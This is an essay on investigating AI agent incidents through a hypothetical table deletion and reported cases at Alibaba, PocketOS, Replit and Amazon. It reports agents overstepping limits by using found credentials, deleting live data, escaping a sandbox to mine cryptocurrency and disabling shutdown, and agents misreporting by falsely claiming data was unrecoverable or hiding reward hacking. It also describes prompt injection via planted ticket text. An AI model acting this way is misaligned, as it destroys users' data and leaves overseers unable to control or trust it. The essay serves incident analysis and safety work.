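# Finding the root cause when an AI agent does damage

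## What an investigator has to decide after an AI agent does damage

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Besides text for a person to read, it produces commands that other software carries out, so it can repair a program, buy a train ticket or empty a database. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) use "incident" to mean an event in which the use of an agent directly or indirectly causes harm, and they expect more incidents as agents spread. After an incident, an investigator has to find out why the agent acted as it did, because the answer determines what needs repair: the model, the software around it, the way people set up the agent, or the agent's exposure to text from strangers.

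The model cannot act on anything by itself. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, compares it to a brain in a vat, which has no hands until a harness supplies them. A harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. The harness sends the model a text containing the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any tool results so far. The model writes its next step, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends it all back, and this loop repeats until the task ends. Because the owner's instructions and a stranger's email reach the model in the same text, the model can end up following instructions in the email as if the owner had given them.

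Permissions determine which of the agent's commands will succeed. They cover the files and databases the agent can open, the credentials (passwords and keys) it holds, and the actions for which the harness must first ask a person. Huang (2026) points out in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* that users ask for a task in ordinary language, but permissions apply to single operations. A long series of permitted operations can add up to a result the user never wanted.

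The investigator's main evidence is usually the transcript, the record of one agent run. It contains the inputs, the tool calls and their results. If the harness keeps it, the transcript also contains the chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes before it acts or answers.

### Four explanations for one deleted table

An agent may do damage because it had the wrong goal, was configured wrongly, was attacked through something it read, or made a mistake. Investigators tend to suspect the first three and overlook mistakes, which are often the hardest of the other causes to tell from a wrong goal.

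Misalignment means that the agent recognised that an action went against what its users or developers wanted and took it anyway, while a mistake means that it caused harm without recognising that it was doing so. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate a model's conduct, makes the same distinction. The distinction depends on the word "recognised", which needs some care because a language model may not have coherent motives like a human's. The essay provisionally counts as a motive any simple factor that helps to explain what a model does across a variety of situations.

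The remaining two explanations concern the agent's surroundings. Misconfiguration means that people set up the agent's permissions, credentials, instructions or environment incorrectly. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in text the agent reads, such as a web page or bug report, and the agent follows them. Ezell and colleagues describe how testers acting as attackers put instructions in an email and got Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

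An investigator can learn little from the damaging action alone, as an invented case shows. A furniture retailer is moving its customer records to a new database, and an engineer tells the company's agent to clear out the old customer data so the migration can run. The database holds a live table named "customers" and a leftover copy named "customers_old". The migration tool can't start while any live record fails its checks, and several hundred are failing. The agent opens the support ticket for the job, which includes a comment from an account that nobody at the company recognizes. The comment calls the "customers" table obsolete and tells whoever runs the migration to delete it first. The agent deletes "customers", using a credential with full rights over the live database, then starts the migration and reports that the cleanup is complete. The harness saved the request, the ticket, the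 commands and the report, but none of the agent's reasoning.

All four explanations fit, because the command in the transcript would be exactly the same in each case. The agent may have recognised that the engineer wanted to keep the live table and deleted it anyway because an empty table passes every check, which would be misalignment. It may have made a mistake and taken "customers" for the leftover copy. The engineer may have meant to supply the credential for a rehearsal copy of the database, where the deletion would have hurt nobody, but pasted in the live one, which would be a misconfiguration. Or the agent may have obeyed the comment in the ticket, which would be a prompt injection.

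Real deletions have been just as ambiguous. Huang retells a case from *Fortune* in which an investor spent days building a product with Replit's coding agent and wrote the key constraints in capital letters. On the ninth day the agent deleted 1,206 executive records. It also created four thousand fake user records and wrongly told the investor that the lost data could not be recovered. Huang reads the fake records as an attempt to hide the damage. That may be right, but the false answer about recovery could also have been a simple mistake.

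People have often suspected misalignment before they had good evidence for it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases of alarming behaviour for which researchers later found a more benign explanation. In one, models working on mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when instructed to allow it. This looked like self-preservation, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced it to confusion over whether finishing the problems or obeying the shutdown took priority. The behaviour disappeared once they told the models which did. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results when testers planted defamatory material about its developer, Anthropic, in the real ones. Anthropic concluded that the model had mistaken the planted material for a prompt injection, which it had been trained to ignore. Because the ten cases were picked to make a point,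 they can't be used to estimate how often alarming behaviour turns out to be benign, but they do show that an investigator can fail to think of the right explanation at all.

The investigator can learn more by changing one thing and rerunning the job on a copy of the database. In the retailer's case, the investigator could remove the comment from the ticket, swap the credential for one that cannot delete live tables, or rewrite the request to name "customers_old" as the only table to delete and "customers" as a table to keep.

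| Explanation | Suspicious text removed | Permissions narrowed | Instruction clarified | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Deletion continues | No damage; the agent still tries and may look for a way round | Deletion continues, at least in some runs | Retrain or withdraw the model; add controls that hold even if the agent works against them |
| Mistake | Deletion continues, unless the text caused the misreading | No damage; the agent still tries, then probably stops or asks | Deletion stops | Clearer names and instructions; a person's approval before destructive commands |
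| Misconfiguration (wrong credential) | Deletion continues | No damage; the agent still issues the command | Deletion stops, but the wrong credential stays in place for the next job | Correct the credential; separate live systems from rehearsal copies |
| Prompt injection | Deletion stops, and so does the attempt | No damage; the agent still tries | Uncertain, since the planted text may still win | Keep strangers' text away from agents with powerful tools; train the model to ignore such text |

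In every row of the permissions column, the agent still issues the command and the command does no harm, so restricting permissions, which any sensible company would do first, gives the investigator almost no evidence about the cause. The agent's next step after the refusal may help a little. If it stops and asks, it probably misread the job. If it looks for another credential, that seems more like misalignment, though overeagerness can produce the same behavior. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts that Anthropic attributed some overly aggressive actions by its Claude Mythos Preview model to a drive to finish the user's task that outweighed the risk. Such overeagerness is hard to classify as either a mistake or misalignment.

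The other two changes separate the explanations better, though their results can mislead. If removing the comment prevents the deletion, prompt injection is the natural explanation, but the agent might have believed the comment as information rather than followed it as an instruction, which would be closer to a mistake. If the deletion still happens under a clear prohibition, misalignment becomes much more likely. If the prohibition prevents the deletion, that is weaker evidence against misalignment, because an explicit rule may also restrain an agent that had been exploiting a vague one. The investigator can check for the wrong credential without a rerun, by reading the settings and asking the engineer which database the job was for. Because a model's output varies between runs, one rerun of each variant settles very little.

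A fix that works therefore does not prove the cause. Suppose the retailer narrows the agent's permissions, loses no table for six months and closes the investigation. The agent could still have attempted the same deletion every week. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an AI company that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, perhaps trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that holds back destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. A company that installs only the filter is assuming this. If the model meant to escape monitoring, it will find a way round the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protection.

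### The blameless postmortem

Software companies already have a routine for such inquiries. After an incident, they write a postmortem, which is an account of what happened, why, and what will change. In a blameless postmortem, investigators ask why an action seemed reasonable at the time, and the company doesn't punish anyone for reporting it.

In *The New View of Human Error*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker describes a 1947 study in which Paul Fitts examined 460 cases labelled "pilot error". In a large share of them, the pilot had confused the flap handle with the landing gear handle, typically raising the gear after landing. Reprimanding the pilot would not have made the handles any easier to tell apart.

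Root cause analysis is a family of methods for establishing how and why an incident occurred. According to *The problem with root cause analysis*, medicine adopted it from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required it for serious incidents since 1995. Its purpose was to look past individual mistakes, but hospitals have had trouble doing that. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* reports a study by Kellogg and colleagues in which the most common results of these analyses were more training and reminders of existing policy, both aimed at correcting the individual. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also finds that it is not uncommon for analyses to stop at human error.

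In 2012, John Allspaw introduced the approach to a wide audience of programmers by describing how Etsy, an online marketplace, used it. Allspaw later reposted the account on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. At Etsy, engineers whose actions contributed to an accident describe, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they observed, what they expected and assumed, and how they understood the order of events. Allspaw argues that an engineer who expects a reprimand leaves out details, so managers know less about how the work gets done, weaknesses stay hidden, and the accident happens again, perhaps to someone else. Etsy still holds the engineers accountable by expecting them to help work out the remedy and teach colleagues how to avoid the same error.

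Google adopted the same principle. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large online services running), traces blamelessness to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill. Google's engineers also decide in advance which events require a postmortem. Any loss of data does, so the furniture retailer would have to write one. The document records the incident, its impact, the actions taken to contain it, the root cause or causes, and the follow-up work to prevent a repeat. Senior engineers then check the draft, including whether the team preserved the key data and whether the stated root cause is deep enough.

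Google's sample postmortem, which a speaker at Conf42 (2022) showed on a slide, describes a 66-minute outage of a search service for Shakespeare's works after the discovery of a new sonnet. It lists, under the plural heading "Root Causes", a cascading failure from exceptionally high load combined with a resource leak. Neither the load nor the leak would have caused the outage alone.

### Whether there is a root cause to find

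In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Richard Cook (1998) argues that the search for a single root cause is misconceived. He argues that hospitals, power stations and transport networks have so many layers of defence that one failure rarely causes an accident. Several small failures have to combine, each necessary but sufficient only together. In his view, an investigator who names one of them "the" root cause is satisfying a social need to blame something specific. Cook adds that knowing the outcome distorts the inquiry, because warning signs look far more obvious afterwards than they did to the people on duty.

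Allspaw applied this to software in Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* (2012), which criticises the "Five Whys", a method in which investigators ask why something happened, then why that happened, and so on in a single chain. The method assumes one sufficient cause at each step, and investigators can easily end the chain at the last person who touched something. The engineer Nancy Leveson makes a related complaint in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, which calls for explanations that go beyond blame and include social and organisational factors. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture notes on Leveson's method of accident analysis, warns of "root cause seduction", in which naming one cause gives people an illusion of control, they fix the symptom, and the same accident returns.

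The notes describe the crash of Comair flight 5191 at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006. The crew took off from runway 26, which was too short for the aircraft, instead of runway 22. Nothing on the aircraft had failed. An investigator could have stopped at the pilots' errors. They did not check the compass heading against the runway, and they broke the rule against idle conversation in the cockpit. But construction work had also made their airport chart wrong. The airport had faxed the airline a notice, but the airline left it out of the flight papers. One tired controller was doing two jobs in the tower, because the instruction to staff them separately had been given only verbally. The two runways also looked much alike from the cockpit. Better paperwork, a second controller or a compass check might each have prevented the takeoff.

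Agent incidents also have several contributing causes. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* quotes Amazon attributing one outage to an engineer who acted on bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. An investigator could end the search for a cause at the engineer, the agent or the wiki. At the furniture retailer, the damage required all or most of four conditions: the vague request, the powerful credential, the open ticket system and the missing approval step.

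In practice, somebody has to choose what to fix. Dekker, in *Cause is Something You Construct*, lists the wish to start investing in countermeasures among the pressures to pinpoint a cause, along with fear and the desire for retribution, but it is a better reason than either of those. A reader who commented on Allspaw's post found the advice abstract and negative, and asked what to do instead in a company where nobody was watching the measurements. Another commenter, Bill Wilson, had learned root cause analysis in the nuclear industry around 1994, when trainers already taught investigators to expect two or three root causes and to look for contributing factors as well. Safety engineers also rank remedies directly. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* describes a "hierarchy of risk controls" that orders remedies by their presumed power to reduce risk, so the ranking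 may not be reliable.

Part of the disagreement is about what "root cause" means. If a root cause is a condition whose removal would have prevented the incident, then each of Cook's necessary conditions qualifies, and his objection rules out a single root cause but not several. A contributing factor is then a condition that made the incident more likely or worse but wasn't enough to produce it.

Cook also warns that blocking the last step before an accident achieves little, because the mixture of hidden faults keeps changing and the identical accident was unlikely to recur anyway. This seems only half true for agents, because the mixture of faults is particular to the retailer, but thousands of other companies may be running the same model. Ezell and colleagues note that problems in training or in a system prompt can cause entire classes of incidents. An investigator ranking causes should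 therefore consider how many other deployments each one could affect. A wrongly pasted credential endangers one retailer, but a readiness to delete live data to pass a check would be present wherever the model is used, so it deserves investigation even if the credential was easier to fix.

The evidence for such a ranking will often be incomplete, and investigators can note this in the postmortem. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe a classification scheme for AI incidents that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential". They also accept that reasonable parties may classify the same incident differently.

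### Blamelessness when one actor is a model

Google's engineers write that a blameless postmortem assumes everyone involved had good intentions and did the right thing with the information they had. This is a sound working rule for human staff, since few of them intend to do damage. With an agent, the investigator has to establish whether it recognised that it was acting against its users' wishes. A postmortem that makes the same assumption about the model rules out misalignment before investigating it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* instead proposes a neutral inquiry, which may find nothing worse than a mistake or may build a case against the model.

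Blamelessness also relies on people talking when they do not fear punishment, and this does not carry over directly to agents either. An agent has no job to lose, and if an engineer asks it afterwards why it deleted the table, its answer is newly generated text that may not match what produced the command. But penalties during training can have a partly similar effect. Ezell and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues finding that penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking in its chain of thought can lead it to hide the behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the task did not intend. A developer who responds to an incident by training the model not to write the incriminating sentences may therefore lose evidence about the next one, just as a manager may by punishing an engineer for a frank account.

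Investigators can still usefully ask Allspaw's question, why the action made sense at the time, about a model if they take it to be about what information the model had. Huang describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to an email account and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until told. It began deleting messages in bulk, and stop commands from the researcher's phone had no effect. The agent's memory system had dropped the instruction to wait, so it would be misleading to conclude that the agent disobeyed. An investigator who stopped there would miss the fix, which is a harness that keeps such constraints in place for the whole run.

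An inquiry can end too early by concluding "the agent did it," just as it can by concluding "human error." The MIT notes treat operator error as a symptom of a system that needs redesign, and it makes sense to treat an agent's error the same way. An investigator would then ask why the agent had a credential for the live database and whether any stranger could write in the ticket system. They would also ask whether anyone decided that the agent could delete tables without approval, or whether someone had switched off the approval step because it slowed the work. These questions matter even if the agent was misaligned, because a misaligned agent does less harm when its permissions are narrow.

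The engineers can answer these questions, but blaming the agent makes it easy for them to avoid doing so. It gets no colleague fired, and the agent can't object. If the retailer fires whoever pasted in the credential, the next engineer in that position will have good reason to blame the model and not mention the credential. The protection Allspaw described therefore matters at least as much when an agent issued the command. It applies to the people who configured and supervised the agent, and investigators can still examine the model's own conduct.

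## Alibaba's training cluster: intruder, firewall error or the agent itself

The furniture retailer knew from the start that its agent had issued the damaging command, but a team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, did not know at first what had set off firewall alarms about its own servers. The team was building an open-source agent called ROME and describes the incident in one passage of a long technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025). The team traced the alarms to an agent's commands but never established why the agent issued them.

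The training system gives an agent a programming task in a sandbox, a closed environment where a program can run without affecting anything else. Automatic tests then score the agent's work, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. ROCK, the software that manages the sandboxes, can run tens of thousands of them at once.

### Tracing the alarms

Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach other machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident and suspected an outside intruder or faulty rules on outgoing traffic.

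An intruder and a firewall error were both reasonable suspicions. Criminals often hijack cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense, and Trend Micro, a security company, has described groups doing this on Alibaba's cloud. According to Alibaba Cloud, its firewall recognises the addresses of common mining pools (groups of miners who share the work and the proceeds) and the protocols they use. This kind of detection can identify the machine that sent the traffic, but not the person or program that caused it.

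The firewall alarms recurred at irregular intervals across several runs, which gave the team a series of timestamps to compare with its system measurements and reinforcement learning records. The comparison showed that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with specific episodes (attempts at a task) in which the agent was calling tools and running code.

Such a match is stronger evidence when those episodes are rare. Suppose agents run code on a server for 95% of the day. Five unrelated alarms would all fall within those periods 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so the match would mean almost nothing. If the episodes fill only 5% of the day, the chance is about 3 in 10 million (0.05⁵). On a busy cluster, the investigator therefore has to tie each alarm to a particular episode on a particular server, rather than just show that some agent was running code at the time, and count the alarms that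 match nothing. The words "specific episodes" suggest that the team did something like this, but *Let It Flow* doesn't give the number of alarms or matches.

Even a perfect match in timing does not rule out a hostile program hidden in the task material. The team drew on more than 20,000 code repositories to build its tasks. If one of them had contained a miner, the mining would also have started while an agent was running code. The team therefore needed the model logs, which showed the agent initiating the tool calls and code that led to the traffic. The agent had opened a connection to an outside machine that could let someone there get past the firewall, and it had diverted some of the training processors to mining.

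*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of later agent incidents, separates evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it acted. The Alibaba team had good evidence that its agent acted, but its report doesn't reproduce the commands, so an outsider cannot check whether the agent wrote the mining command itself or ran something that turned out to contain it.

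It is also unclear which model was acting. Press reports named ROME, but the technical report refers only to "the agent" and describes the incident in its chapter on preparing training data. That chapter describes collecting example runs from several language models. For one stage of ROME's training, the examples came from stronger "teacher" models, including Claude and a large Qwen model. But the passage on the incident refers to reinforcement learning records, which suggests the agent was ROME. Outside readers noticed the inconsistency in March 2026. The model's identity matters because the team's reinforcement learning can't explain the behavior of a model that never went through it.

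### What each record contributed

| Record | What it showed | Likely conclusion without it |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall log | Which servers sent suspicious traffic, and when | Nothing wrong, or unusually slow and expensive training |
| Training records with times | Which episodes were under way at those moments | An intruder or faulty network rules |
| Model logs | The tool calls the agent made in those episodes | Possibly a hostile program in the task material |
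| Task prompts | No request for the connection or the mining | Possibly an instruction from a person |

The team would not have started investigating without the firewall log. *Let It Flow* notes that the first sign of trouble came from security monitoring, not from the training curves, the graphs that track a model's progress. The log was also independent of the agent, since the firewall recorded traffic whether or not the agent's transcript mentioned it.

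A transcript can easily omit a connection that an agent opens. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), which proposes checking agents' records against declared limits, uses the Alibaba incident as an example. If an agent opens a connection through a tool that records the destination, software can check it against a list of permitted destinations. This check misses a connection that the agent opens with a shell command, because the tool doesn't record the destination.

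If the team had seen only the firewall log, it would probably have cleaned the servers, changed the passwords and tightened the firewall rules. The tighter rules might have stopped the traffic, and the team could then have closed the case without learning that an agent had caused the traffic.

The matching did not rule out a fault in the network rules, however. ROCK is designed to restrict each sandbox's network access, yet the team reports that the agent connected to an external address. *Let It Flow* doesn't explain how. The rules may have allowed connections that they should have blocked, or the agent may have found a way around them. If the rules were faulty, the team's early suspicion of a misconfiguration was partly right, and the faulty rules were one root cause, alongside whatever led the agent to attempt the connection.

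### Testing the reinforcement learning explanation

The team reports that no task prompt asked for the connection or the mining, and that the tasks did not require either. This rules out a direct request, but not prompt injection through a repository file or a tool's output. The team knew of this danger, because it later planted hostile instructions to train the model to resist them. The team doesn't say whether anyone searched what the agent had read before the alarms.

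*Let It Flow* identifies neither the machine at the other end of the outside connection nor the account that a miner normally needs to receive the proceeds. If either belonged to a criminal group, planted text or code would become the leading explanation. An employee's account would suggest an inside job, and a dummy account copied from a manual would suggest that the agent was imitating a miner.

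Its own explanation is that the events were "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization", where RL is reinforcement learning. Some readers take this to mean that mining was an instrumental goal, which in AI safety research is a goal that an agent pursues because it helps with many others, as money and computing power do. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident with this idea. Others take the weaker reading that mining served no goal, and that training had made the agent more likely to run commands of all kinds, some of which were harmful.

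The report's reward rule allows a rough test. A run earned a positive reward only if the agent's work passed all the tests for its task. The team started from a simple learning rule called REINFORCE. Take a simplified case with one choice, in which a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0. If the agent takes an action *a* with probability p(*a*), the average push that training gives to that action is proportional to:

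p(*a*) × [P(pass given *a*) − P(pass)]

P(pass) is the share of all runs that pass, and P(pass given *a*) is the share that pass among runs where the agent took action *a*. Suppose 40% of all runs pass. If runs with mining also pass 40% of the time, the bracket is zero, and training on average doesn't change how common mining is. If mining slows the work so that only 30% of those runs pass, the bracket is −0.1 and training discourages mining.

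So the reward would have encouraged mining only if mining tended to occur in runs that passed the tests, and the team says the tasks did not require it. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes mining as a route to a high score, which the evidence does not establish. Reward hacking, which comes up again with OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, would require the harmful act to help raise the score.

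The weaker reading passes this test. The reward didn't depend on what else the agent did along the way, so training put little pressure on the agent to stop mining that didn't interfere with the task. Training could also have reinforced mining by chance, because the learning rule strengthens the steps in a successful run, including useless ones. ROME's final algorithm divides each run into chunks that usually end in a tool call and gives more credit to later chunks, but an irrelevant chunk in a successful run can still receive some. This could help explain why the mining persisted, but not how it began. Live Science suggests that the training data may have included material on mining, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

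The team probably had the data to test its explanation better. Its training software records which version of the model began each run, so the team could have counted violations for each version. The explanation would be much stronger if the rate had risen during reinforcement learning, but the same behaviour before reinforcement learning began would cast serious doubt on it. *Let It Flow* mentions a statistical analysis of the logs but publishes only the resulting categories of unsafe behaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid claim "causal support" for a theory only where evidence distinguishes it from its rivals. By that standard, reinforcement learning is a plausible cause of the mining but not an established one.

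### A security audit that went too far?

The story reached a wide audience in March 2026 through coverage such as Axios's *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios's questions. A different account then appeared in a post on X, which readers took to come from Alibaba. According to the post, a model assigned to investigate abnormal processor use on a server departed from its instructions by simulating a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. An unnamed commenter on PauseAI's *AI caught cheating on tests and mining crypto* gave a similar account, without evidence, and considered the incident minor because a human doing the same audit might also run typical malware to compare its processor use.

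If the agent's task was an audit, the mining would be much easier to explain. Alibaba Cloud tells customers who suspect an infected server to look for unknown processes that use a lot of processor time, and Trend Micro reports that attackers use hijacked servers mostly for mining, so mining is an obvious suspect when a processor is busy for no known reason. On this account, the agent probably misjudged how far the audit allowed it to go. The team's statement that no prompt requested mining could still be true, but it would leave out the most useful fact about the task, which is that it was an audit.

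The post doesn't fit the technical report very well, though. It says everything happened inside a strictly isolated sandbox and affected nothing outside it, but the report describes activity beyond the intended sandbox and a connection to an external address. The post also says that monitoring caught the problem immediately, whereas in the report the alarms recurred across several runs and the team first suspected someone else. A simulated miner also doesn't explain the outside connection or the attempts to reach internal machines. The post may describe only one of several episodes, or a separate incident. The team could clear up much of this by publishing the transcript of one mining episode and its task prompt.

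The team made fixes without settling the cause. It built training scenarios covering spontaneous harmful actions, planted instructions and breaches of operating rules, and paired them with example runs in which the agent stayed safe. Axios reports that the team also tightened the restrictions on the model. Such broad fixes were sensible because the team could not tell which kind of problem it had faced.

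## PocketOS and Amazon: deletions blamed on permissions and on the agent

Jer Crane had much more evidence than Alibaba's team. Crane founded PocketOS, a small company that makes booking, payment and vehicle-tracking software for car rental firms. On Friday, 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. Within ten minutes, Crane knew enough to complain publicly to the hosting company, Railway. Crane had the exact command and, soon afterwards, a written explanation from the agent. People still disagree about whether to blame the agent's choice or the permissions that allowed the deletion.

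### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a code editor that acts as the harness, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the company's systems, when it hit a "credential mismatch". Crane doesn't describe the mismatch further.

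The agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is a unit of disk storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Deleting the volume required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token for adding and removing web addresses, but it also gave full authority over the company's Railway account. Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew this. The agent sent one deletion command containing the volume's ID. Railway did not ask for confirmation, and the live database was gone nine seconds later.

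The deletion also erased the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Railway's documentation mentioned this, but Crane thought the warning was hard to find. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

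The data had survived. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had restored it within 30 minutes of getting involved (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite, whatever the customer's settings.

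PocketOS may have been lucky that the agent deleted the whole volume. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had erased data inside a database asked for the same recovery. The reply called the two cases "very different scenarios", because Railway keeps a snapshot in case a whole volume is deleted, as happened to PocketOS.

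ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report includes no answer from either. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands which might damage live systems, and notes that Cursor's published advice emphasises human approval for privileged operations. Crane also reports that in December 2025 a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which should stop the agent from changing anything until a person approves. The bug shows that Cursor's protections could fail, but Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS was using Plan Mode.

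### What would have prevented the loss

Crane's and Railway's accounts together give at least nine conditions. Removing any one of them would probably have prevented the deletion or made it easy to undo.

| Condition | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion as the fix and did not ask first | Model |
| The agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file | Model |
| The agent did not check whether the volume held live data | Model |
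| The command ran without a person's approval | Harness, or the customer if PocketOS had switched approval off |
| The token sat in a file the agent could read | Customer |
| The token had authority over the whole account | Hosting company, for making this the easy choice; customer, for creating the token |
| Deletion through the API took effect at once | Hosting company |
| The ordinary backups disappeared with the volume | Hosting company |
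| PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere | Customer |

Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion. The older route that the agent used had no such delay, and Railway added one after the incident. With that delay, the agent would still have issued the command, but Crane could have undone the deletion before most customers noticed.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane writes that every Railway token has complete authority. Abdelwahab answers that PocketOS could have used a token limited to a single project or to one environment within it, but concedes that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. This supports Crane's complaint that nothing warned PocketOS.

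The narrower token might not have saved the database. Railway's project tokens limit where a program can act, but Abdelwahab doesn't describe them as limiting which operations it can run there. If PocketOS needed the token to manage web addresses for its live service, a token restricted to the live environment could probably still have deleted the live volume. Restricting tokens by type of operation, as Crane proposed, would have blocked the command.

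### Too much authority, or misuse of it

Railway partly blamed both the token and the agent. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully empowered token had called an outdated part of Railway's system. Crane presented the incident as a failure by Cursor and Railway, and left the question of the model's responsibility for a later post. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. The OECD labels that summary as AI-generated, and it fits Crane's account poorly. The agent seems to have understood the task but misjudged what it was allowed to do to finish it.

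Blaming the token is practical because the fix doesn't depend on the agent's motives. A token that can't delete volumes protects the database from a confused agent, a hostile one, a thief or a tired employee. But the token's permissions explain only why the command worked. The PocketOS agent looked for another credential after it hit an obstacle, which was also the warning sign in the furniture retailer's case, and a narrower token would not have changed that tendency.

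The case against the agent is that PocketOS never gave it the token for this job, and finding a credential doesn't entitle an agent to use it. However, coding agents often need credentials from project files for legitimate work, and this agent may have had no way to tell what the token was for. Its conduct is much harder to excuse if the file labelled the token as one for web addresses, but Crane doesn't describe the label.

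Taking the token and deleting the volume are easier to explain separately. Deleting storage in a staging environment can be ordinary maintenance, so an agent that wrongly believed the volume belonged to staging made a mistake about what it was deleting. That belief does little to explain why it used a token from an unrelated file. Using the token looks more like the overeagerness Anthropic saw in Claude Mythos Preview, and it would be worth investigating even if the volume had belonged to staging.

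Railway's permissions and the agent's behavior were therefore both root causes. Railway could fix its part faster, and it did, but the agent's readiness to borrow credentials could do damage well beyond Railway's customers. Crane didn't publish the reasoning the agent wrote before the command or say where it found the volume's ID, and an investigator would want both to judge how serious that readiness was. If the ID came from a settings page marked "production", for example, a simple mix-up would be much less likely.

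### The confession

After the deletion, the agent was asked why it had done it, and Crane published its answer. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had not read Railway's documentation. It quoted its safety rules and concluded, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane treats this as an admission "on the record, in writing". Landymore pointed out in Futurism that Crane's account relies heavily on it.

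Like any such answer, the confession was new text generated from the transcript. The transcript showed that nobody had requested a deletion and that the agent hadn't looked anything up beforehand. The confession is probably accurate on these points, but it adds no evidence beyond what Crane could have read in the transcript.

One part of the confession seems to claim too much guilt. The rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover it. The agent may well have broken the spirit of the rule, and it argued in the confession that deleting a volume is worse than the examples the rule lists. But a reader who trusted the confession would conclude that the agent had ignored an explicit prohibition, which is stronger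 evidence of misalignment than failing to extend a rule to a new case.

The agent's most important statement, that it guessed the volume belonged to staging, can't be checked against anything Crane published. If it is true, the agent destroyed live data by mistake. But the model might have written the same sentence whatever had led to the command, because a wrong guess is the most natural explanation for anyone reading the transcript. Experiments on models' reports about themselves give further reason for caution. An investigator could give the transcript to a model that had no part in the incident and ask it to explain the deletion as if it had been the agent. If that model wrote much the same confession, the original would be weak evidence of what led to the command.

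The confession is still useful for deciding what to check. The agent wrote that it had not verified whether the volume's ID was "shared across environments". If staging and the live service did share a volume, someone had connected staging to live data, and that misconfiguration would be a tenth condition for the table. PocketOS or Railway could check this in the settings.

### Replit's false statement about recovery

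The Replit deletion of July 2025 shows the risk of relying on an agent's account of what happened. The investor in Huang's version was Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people building software companies. The agent said recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the restore anyway, and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

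The agent may not have known that the restore could work. SaaStr's own account describes the false answer as deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. The Stack found that Replit's introductory user guide described the restore feature and stated that it covered database changes, so the agent was confidently wrong about something a person could have looked up. The answer was a lie only if the agent knew the restore could work, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

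When Lemkin questioned the agent, it also gave panic as its motive, writing that it had panicked after its database queries came back empty, according to Fortune (2025). SaaStr later repeated the panic, in quotation marks, in its explanation of the incident. It would be useful to check the logs to confirm that the queries returned nothing just before the deletion, but the word "panicked" adds only a human-sounding link between the two events. The agent also rated the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale when Lemkin asked, so it seems to have been ready to answer almost any question about itself.

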